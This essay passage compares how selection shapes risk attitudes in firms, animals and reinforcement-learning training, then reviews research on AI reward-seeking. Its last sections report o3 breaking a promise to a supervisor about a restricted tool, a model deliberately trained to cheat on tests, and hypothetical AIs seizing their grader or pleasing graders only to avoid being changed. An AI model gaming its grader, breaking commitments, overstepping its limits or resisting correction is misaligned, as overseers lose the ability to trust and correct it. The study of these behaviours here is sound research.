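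The theorem has three main economic assumptions, along with a technical one about smoothness:

- The firm always has an option with positive average earnings, but no option is free of risk.
- Returns diminish, so that an extra dollar of capital raises the firm's highest possible average earnings by less than the interest on that dollar.
- A firm that runs out of capital closes and cannot raise more.

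Because returns diminish, once reserves pass a certain level, another dollar is worth more to the owners than to the firm. The profit-maximizing policy is to pay out nothing below that level and everything above it. Reserves therefore never grow past that level, and a long enough run of losses will empty them from any starting point. Such a run is certain to come eventually, and Dutta and Radner show that the expected wait is finite.

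Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and the interest rate is 5%. Their formulas put the ceiling at about $84 million. A firm that starts there and follows the profit-maximizing policy lasts about 120 years on average. A second firm starts with the same reserve but pays out a constant $5 million a year and keeps the rest. If m is average yearly earnings, w the yearly payout, y the starting reserve and s the variance of earnings, its probability of surviving forever is

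1 − e^(−2(m − w)y / s)

which is about 88%. The second firm's owners pay heavily for this safety. Its expected payouts are worth about $94 million today, and the first firm's are worth $200 million.

When its reserve is nearly empty, the maximizer chooses the option with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance, just as a firm that cared only about survival would. It takes larger risks as it grows richer. This pattern is the opposite of the energy budget rule, but it makes sense for a firm that can fail at any moment, and it resembles the caution of a shrew that may starve before dusk.

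Dutta and Radner then ask which firms remain after a long time. Investors will fund some firms that do not maximize profit, provided that the best firms' potential returns differ enough, or that none of the start-up money goes to unrecoverable costs. New firms enter every period in the same mix. The maximizers keep failing, so their average number levels off. Firms that will never fail accumulate, so the maximizers' share of all surviving firms eventually approaches zero.

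This last step does not carry over to animals. In the model, the mix of new firms does not depend on which older firms did well, whereas young birds inherit the habits of the birds that bred. The money a firm pays out also leaves the model, but an animal's closest equivalent to a payout is its offspring. The profit-maximizing firm in the example pays out about $1.3 billion on average before it fails, enough to start 15 firms like itself. If each firm's payouts started more firms of its own type, the profit-maximizing firm would found one about every eight years and the safer firm one about every 17. The profit-maximizing type would then spread faster even though all its members are certain to fail, just as every animal is certain to die.

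Dutta and Radner acknowledge a similar exception in economics. If rivals could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, investors would never put money into a firm that didn't maximize profit. They also mention a related model in which firms that put survival first come to outnumber profit maximizers, though the few maximizers that remain hold most of the wealth.

A model in which success feeds back into growth gives the opposite result. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, assume that firms can expand only by reinvesting their own earnings. A firm that maximizes profit then drives out one that does not, if the maximizer's rate of return is consistently higher and the two owners are equally patient. If one owner is more patient, survival depends on the rate of return multiplied by the weight the owner gives to next year's consumption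 relative to this year's. A firm that turns each dollar into $1.10 and whose owner has a weight of 0.95 scores 1.045. It will drive out a firm that turns each dollar into $1.15 but whose owner has a weight of 0.90, which scores 1.035, because the less patient owner spends too much of the earnings.

Reinvestment resembles inheritance much more closely than Dutta and Radner's unchanging stream of new firms does. But Blume and Easley's model has no element of chance, so a run of losses can't ruin a profitable firm. Animal populations, such as the birds in the wood, have both inheritance and chance events like harsh winters. The faster breeders' share of the population grows in every ordinary year, and whether they keep that gain depends on how often harsh winters come and how many of the faster breeders die in them.

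## Which decision styles selection in training favours

Developers of AI systems also select among ways of behaving, mainly through reinforcement learning. A program tries a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make what it did in its better attempts more likely. The program's way of choosing actions is its policy, and each attempt is an episode. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) estimates that current training uses about a million environments and that reinforcement learning now uses more computing power, on balance, than the earlier stage in which language models learn from text.

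A harsh winter can wipe out a lineage of birds, but a learner that fails an episode only gets a low score and starts the next one. If a whole training run goes wrong, developers can return to a saved copy. A lineage's main reason to be cautious therefore doesn't apply in training. Suppose a policy can either gamble, scoring 2.0 in good episodes and 0.4 in bad ones, or play steadily, scoring 1.1 in good episodes and 1.0 in bad ones. These scores match the growth factors of the gambling and steady birds. The gambling birds dwindled because their growth factors multiplied from year to year, whereas scores from separate episodes add up. After ten good episodes and ten bad ones, gambling has scored 24 points and steady play 21, so training reinforces gambling.

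In a common simplified model, p is the probability that the policy gambles, a is the average score from gambling and b is the average score from steady play. Each round of training then changes p by an amount proportional to

p(1 − p)(a − b)

Biologists use the same equation for two types competing in a very large population. It has no variance term, so it includes no penalty like the one Gillespie calculated for bad luck shared by a whole lineage.

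Chance can still bias a learner towards caution. Suppose a gamble has a 1% chance of yielding 1,000 points and otherwise yields nothing, while a safe strategy always yields 5. The gamble is twice as good on average, but a learner that tries it 25 times has a 78% chance of never winning. Training will then have made the policy less likely to choose the gamble, and the policy may stop trying it before it ever wins. This is a failure to find the maximum, and more exploration would correct it.

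Evolutionary algorithms are closer to biology because they keep a population of policies, copy the ones that score best and add random changes. Hintze and colleagues simulated individuals that evolved in this way, and these became cautious when the population was small and one gamble decided each individual's reproduction. A developer can avoid most of that effect by averaging each policy's score over more episodes. In a population of 100, a gamble that pays 2 or 0 carries a penalty of about 1% if one episode decides each policy's score, but only about 0.01% if the score is an average over 100 independent episodes.

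*From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning relies on biologically implausible assumptions, and proposes adding populations, several objectives and social structure to make it more useful for explaining animals. Most AI training is simpler than that, and the decision style it favours depends largely on how the grader turns results into scores.

### Pass-or-fail scoring

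Many training tasks have an answer that a program can check, such as code that must pass a set of tests. The grader typically gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The expected reward is then the probability of passing, so a policy that maximizes its expected reward maximizes its chance of reaching a threshold. The optimal-foraging reply uses the same reasoning, with the food an animal needs to survive a winter night as the threshold.

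Suppose a model can write a program in either of two styles, and the program must finish within a time limit. Style A takes 90 milliseconds on average with a standard deviation of 5, and style B takes 80 with a standard deviation of 20. If running times follow a normal distribution, the chances of passing are:

| Time limit | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 70 milliseconds | 0.003% | 30.9% |

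Training with the generous limit strengthens style A, even though style A is slower on average. Training with the strict limit strengthens style B, because only an unusually fast run can pass. As under the energy budget rule, the better choice between steady and variable results depends on whether the average result would meet the requirement. A program that finishes in 60 milliseconds scores no better than one that finishes in 99, so the trained policy will look like a satisficer to anyone who expected it to maximize speed.

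The policy can learn this without estimating its own error, because training exposes it to the actual frequencies of fast and slow runs, much as selection exposes a lineage to the actual frequencies of good and bad winters. Like selection, training can favour a style that does poorly when conditions change. If users' machines are 20% slower than the ones used in training, style A will meet the 100-millisecond limit only 9% of the time and style B 57%. Carmel and Ben-Haim's rule would have favoured style B from the start, because its average time can rise by 25% before it misses the limit, while style A's can rise by only 11%.

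So there is a case for robustness in AI training when conditions after training differ from those during it. But choosing the style that is faster on average would also have led to B, so the example doesn't favour satisficing as such. A developer who expected slower machines could also keep the pass-or-fail reward and train on machines of many speeds. The policy would still be maximizing, but over a wider range of conditions.

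### When failure ends the episode

A maximizer has another reason for caution if a mistake ends the episode and forfeits everything it could still have earned. Suppose a safe action earns 1 point a step, and a risky one earns 1.2 but has a 1% chance of ending the episode after each step. If the policy takes the risky action at every one of N steps, it earns on average

1.2 × (1 − 0.99^N) / 0.01

| Steps in the episode | Always safe | Always risky | Safe until the last 19 steps |
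|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 38 | 38 | 38.1 | 39.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 76.1 | 101.9 |

In a short episode the risk is worth taking, but taking it at every step of a 100-step episode earns about a quarter fewer points than playing safe. Each risky step gains 0.2 points but carries a 1% chance of losing all the points still to come, so the risk is worth taking only when the remaining steps are worth less than 20 points. The best policy (last column) therefore plays safe for 81 steps and takes the risk for the last 19, although its objective never changes. Kacelnik and Bateson's shrew should gamble only near dusk for a similar reason.

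A developer can change this behaviour without changing the task by adjusting the discount factor, which reinforcement learning often uses to reduce the value of later rewards. With a factor of 0.9, a point on the next step is worth 0.9 now, and a point on the step after that is worth 0.81. In an episode with no fixed end, the safe action is better here only if the factor is above about 0.95. At 0.9, the learner gives the future so little weight that it takes the risk every time.

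Agents trained to forage can develop elaborate habits under ordinary reward. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) built ForageWorld, an environment where agents have to explore, remember where food is and survive in arenas that differ from one another. Agents with a simple form of memory developed structured exploration, a memory for several features of each patch, and what the researchers call implicit planning. Foraging insects and rodents show similar behaviours. Because planning appeared in these agents without anyone building it in, it is risky to infer an animal's decision rule from its behaviour.

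### Scoring the best of several attempts

Developers sometimes let a model attempt a problem several times and keep the best answer. If they also train it on the best score in each set, variability becomes valuable. Suppose one policy always takes the same approach, which reliably solves half of all problems but never solves the rest. A second policy varies its approach and has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each independent attempt.

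| Attempts | Consistent policy, best attempt passes | Varied policy, best attempt passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 51% |
| 4 | 50% | 76% |
| 8 | 50% | 94% |

With the same policies and the same task, the way attempts are counted determines which policy training favours. Training on single attempts favours the consistent policy, and training on the best of eight favours the varied one. If all eight attempts had to pass, the consistent policy would still succeed half the time, and the varied one would succeed less than once in 10,000.

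Scoring only the best attempt in a set favours variable behaviour over steady behaviour, much as a strict cut-off for breeding favours variable animals over steady ones. But comparing attempts does not by itself create a cut-off. GRPO, the algorithm that Lambert lists for DeepSeek's R1, runs a group of attempts at the same problem and strengthens those that score above the group's average. Attempts further above the average have more influence, and a below-average attempt weakens a habit without removing it.

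### Learners built with a target

Some researchers have built satisficing into the learner itself. They usually study it in bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it doesn't know. The usual measure of failure is regret, the total payoff lost by not always choosing the best option.

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyse a learner with a target payoff S. It gives each option the value

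share of past tries × (average payoff so far − S)

and picks the option with the highest value. Suppose that in 100 tries it has chosen option A 80 times for an average payoff of 0.5, and option B 20 times for an average of 0.4. With a target of 0.3, A is worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and B is worth 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the learner stays with the familiar option. With a target of 0.6, A is worth −0.08 and B −0.04, and it switches to B, which looks worse but which it has tried less. The learner is conservative when it is meeting its target and exploratory when it is not. Shinriki and colleagues compare this to the way a forager's attitude to risk depends on its energy budget.

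An unattainable target keeps the learner exploring indefinitely. Suppose options A and B have true averages of 0.5 and 0.4, and the target is 0.6. Each try of an option makes its shortfall count for more, which sends the learner back to the other option. The learner settles at about two tries of A for every try of B, and loses an average of 0.033 per try compared with always choosing A. In Shinriki and colleagues' simulations, letting the learner adjust its target from experience reduced regret.

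They also show that the rule resembles Bayesian updating with the target as the starting estimate for every option. The learner's implied estimate of an option is

(1 − share of tries) × S + share of tries × average payoff so far

If the learner tries an option 20 times, gets an average of 0.2 and then abandons it, its estimate for that option is 0.52 after 100 tries across all options, given a target of 0.6. After 1,000 tries the estimate has risen to 0.59, because the old results make up a smaller share of the total. The learner gradually becomes willing to try the option again without discarding any data. Biologists could test for such a rule, since a forager using it should return to abandoned patches even without evidence that the patches have improved.

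A satisficing learner can do very well by a maximizer's standard if somebody sets the right target. If the best two options average 0.5 and 0.4, only the best meets a target midway between them, at 0.45, so satisficing and maximizing amount to the same thing. Shinriki and colleagues cite a proof that total regret stays finite with such a target. By contrast, Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, describe a classic result that a standard maximizing learner's regret must keep growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of tries.

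The comparison is unequal because the satisficer's target of 0.45 contains information that the maximizer lacks. It lies between the average payoff of the best option and those of all the others. A learner without that information could easily set the target too low, at 0.3, and settle for option B. Its regret would then be 0.1 per try by the usual measure, but zero by a measure that counts only shortfalls below the target. Shinriki and colleagues say that their main aim was not to show that a method is superior.

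Reverdy and colleagues defined several satisficing objectives for bandit problems and showed that they are equivalent to standard problems with maximizing objectives, which undercuts the contrast between satisficing and maximizing. In one group of objectives, the learner seeks an option whose average payoff exceeds a threshold. In the other, which they call "robust satisficing", it seeks to have each individual payoff exceed the threshold. If payoffs follow a normal distribution, the calculation is the same as for Stephens's winter bird. With a threshold of 0.7, an option that averages 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1 exceeds it 97.7% of the time, while one that averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 exceeds it 72.6% of the time. The standard deviation here is how much the payoff actually varies, so the learner is robust against bad luck with known odds, while an info-gap satisficer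 guards against being wrong about the odds.

So neither set of experiments tests Carmel and Ben-Haim's claim. An experimenter could test it by giving two learning programs the same choice as the bird in the 2005 model, with an hour left and a threshold of 100 units. One program would maximize its intake and the other would choose the more robust option. After training, the experimenter would cut both yields by the same percentage. A cut of 65% would starve only the intake maximizer.

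The experiment would also need a learner trained only to maximize survival, with yields that varied during training. If yield cuts from 0 to 80% were equally likely, the forager would survive 83.3% of the time by staying and 79.9% by moving, so this maximizer would also learn to stay. The experiment would show a separate advantage for the info-gap rule only if foragers using it survived more often than this learner under conditions new to both.

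### Satisficing that training produces

Designing a learner with a target is different from training one that comes to satisfice. The policy that learned to write slower and steadier programs has no target in its design, and it stops seeking speed because the grader doesn't reward it. Shinriki and colleagues' learner has an explicit target, but with S at 0.45 it ends up choosing exactly as a maximizer would. An observer who saw only their choices would probably conclude that the policy has a target and that Shinriki and colleagues' learner does not.

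A good-enough policy may also be a stage on the way to a better one. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) argues mathematically that reinforcement learning should move a neural network from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. In an experiment on a small grid world, regret fell in sharp steps while a measure of the policy's complexity rose in steps, a pattern the paper calls "opposing staircases". If a developer stopped training at an early step, the policy would be simple and adequate, but it would resemble a satisficer only because training had not finished. The animals in Liang and Brinkman's simulations kept second-rate habits for a comparable reason, because selection against those habits was weak.

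### What varied training strengthens

Training changes what a policy responds to as well as how much risk it takes. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes the behavioural selection model, in which a cognitive pattern is any computation inside an AI system that influences its actions. Patterns gain or lose influence through selection. A pattern might be a trick that works on a single kind of puzzle, or a general habit of working out what the grader will check.

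Safety researchers call the second habit reward-seeking. They worry about it because a policy can earn high scores by doing what its developers intend or by pursuing the grader's approval, and the two look the same whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Reward-seeking isn't inevitable, though. *Physics of RL* points out that a policy could in principle memorize a good action for every training situation without representing reward.

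*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when reward-seeking should win out over local skills. In each episode, the policy either reasons about reward or relies on local skills. Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score, and each improves faster the more the policy uses it. Practice in one environment also helps in others. In a single environment, reward-seeking can take over because it starts out more effective or because it improves quickly enough to catch up. Adding environments favours reward-seeking further if it transfers between them at least as well as local skills do.

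A rough calculation shows how variety in training environments can favour general habits over local tricks. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 episodes, a local trick takes 50 episodes to learn in each environment, and a general habit takes 500 episodes in any mixture of environments. With one environment, the policy learns the trick long before the habit. With 100 environments, it gets ten episodes in each, too few to learn any of the tricks, but all 1,000 contribute to the habit. In simulations of the toy model, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominate even when it was very rare at the start. The rarer it was, the more environments this took, and the relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales.

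Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantitatively describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research verified the framework empirically across training pipelines and models. They argue that such measurements offer a way to test the qualitative arguments that now dominate the field.

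The toy model's prediction about variety is plausible, but reward-seeking is not the only behaviour that generalizes. One reader replied to *Physics of RL* that arithmetic also generalizes well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Following the user's intentions could be a general strategy too. Varied training might strengthen any of these, and which one it favours most depends on how well each scores and how easily the policy learns it. Another reader wanted the model to include a penalty for each skill. Reasoning about the grader may not be worth learning if it only helps a policy that already has the local skill. The toy model assumes that reward-seeking has an advantage on average, and this still needs to be measured.

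### Evidence from OpenAI's o3

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to measure it in a language model. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. The documents for one copy implied that the grader rewards a certain style of code while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The measure, called the grader gap, is

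rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when the grader prefers the opposite

A model that ignored the grader and followed the other party would have a negative gap, and one that responded to neither would have a gap of zero. Swapping the preferences matters because documents about a coding style might make the model use that style more, no matter who the documents say likes it.

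The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and a fictional European regulation, the gaps changed comparatively little. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, averages these results over 14 coding evaluations and reports that the trend was stronger in some than in others.

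The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't complete the task without it. An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if they said that it rewards honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate of promise-breaking, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general, but that general effect can't explain the difference between the two sets.

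Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. That version had a gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the original. A cheating version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had not learned to cheat as thoroughly.

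This is good evidence that o3 became more sensitive to its grader during training. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the variety of environments, because it compares earlier and later stages of one run, and the model also became more capable during that run. Isolating the effect of variety would require holding the amount of training fixed while changing the number of environments, as *Physics of RL* proposes doing with small models.

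The effect may also depend on the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so one failed replication doesn't overturn the o3 result. But it does mean that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards does not always produce reward-seeking.

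### Why a robust strategy can still be ambitious

Reward-seeking can work in many environments without being a form of robust satisficing. Ben-Haim's robustness is a margin of error around a fixed requirement, and a reward-seeker need not have any level of reward that counts as enough. How far it goes depends on how the score responds to further effort. If it runs a simulated business and its score is the profit, it has a reason to seek more profit at every level.

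Under pass-or-fail scoring, the policy gains nothing from exceeding the pass mark, but it can still gain by making a pass more likely. Suppose it has a 99% chance of passing, and each further check halves the remaining chance of failure. The first check adds 0.5 percentage points to its expected score, the second 0.25, the third 0.125 and the fourth about 0.06. If each check also carries a penalty of 0.1 points, the policy should stop after three. If there is no penalty, another check always raises its expected score. A bird in the same position would stop sooner, because it can't watch for hawks while it is making sure of tonight's food.

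An AI system trying to make sure it passes could eventually interfere with the grader. Højmark and colleagues note that in the extreme case a reward-seeker might try to seize the reward process. They did not observe this in o3, but the possibility shows why a threshold in the scoring rule does not guarantee modest behaviour.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* is more hopeful. It argues that unintended motivations such as reward-seeking may well take few resources to satisfy. If developers gave such a system the reward it wanted, as long as they had not caught it acting dangerously, it would have less to gain from taking power from them. This depends on the system having modest wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as one that wants a high reward on the current episode. Such a system would have little use for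 resources that arrive after the episode ends. But the article also warns that training could just as plausibly produce related motivations, which carry different risks.

Training scores may not reveal why a model seeks a grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other goal, such as by avoiding changes to itself. Both would pass the same tests while a grader was watching. A developer could satisfy the first model with a high score, but the second would want whatever its other goal required and might stop pleasing graders once they could no longer affect it.
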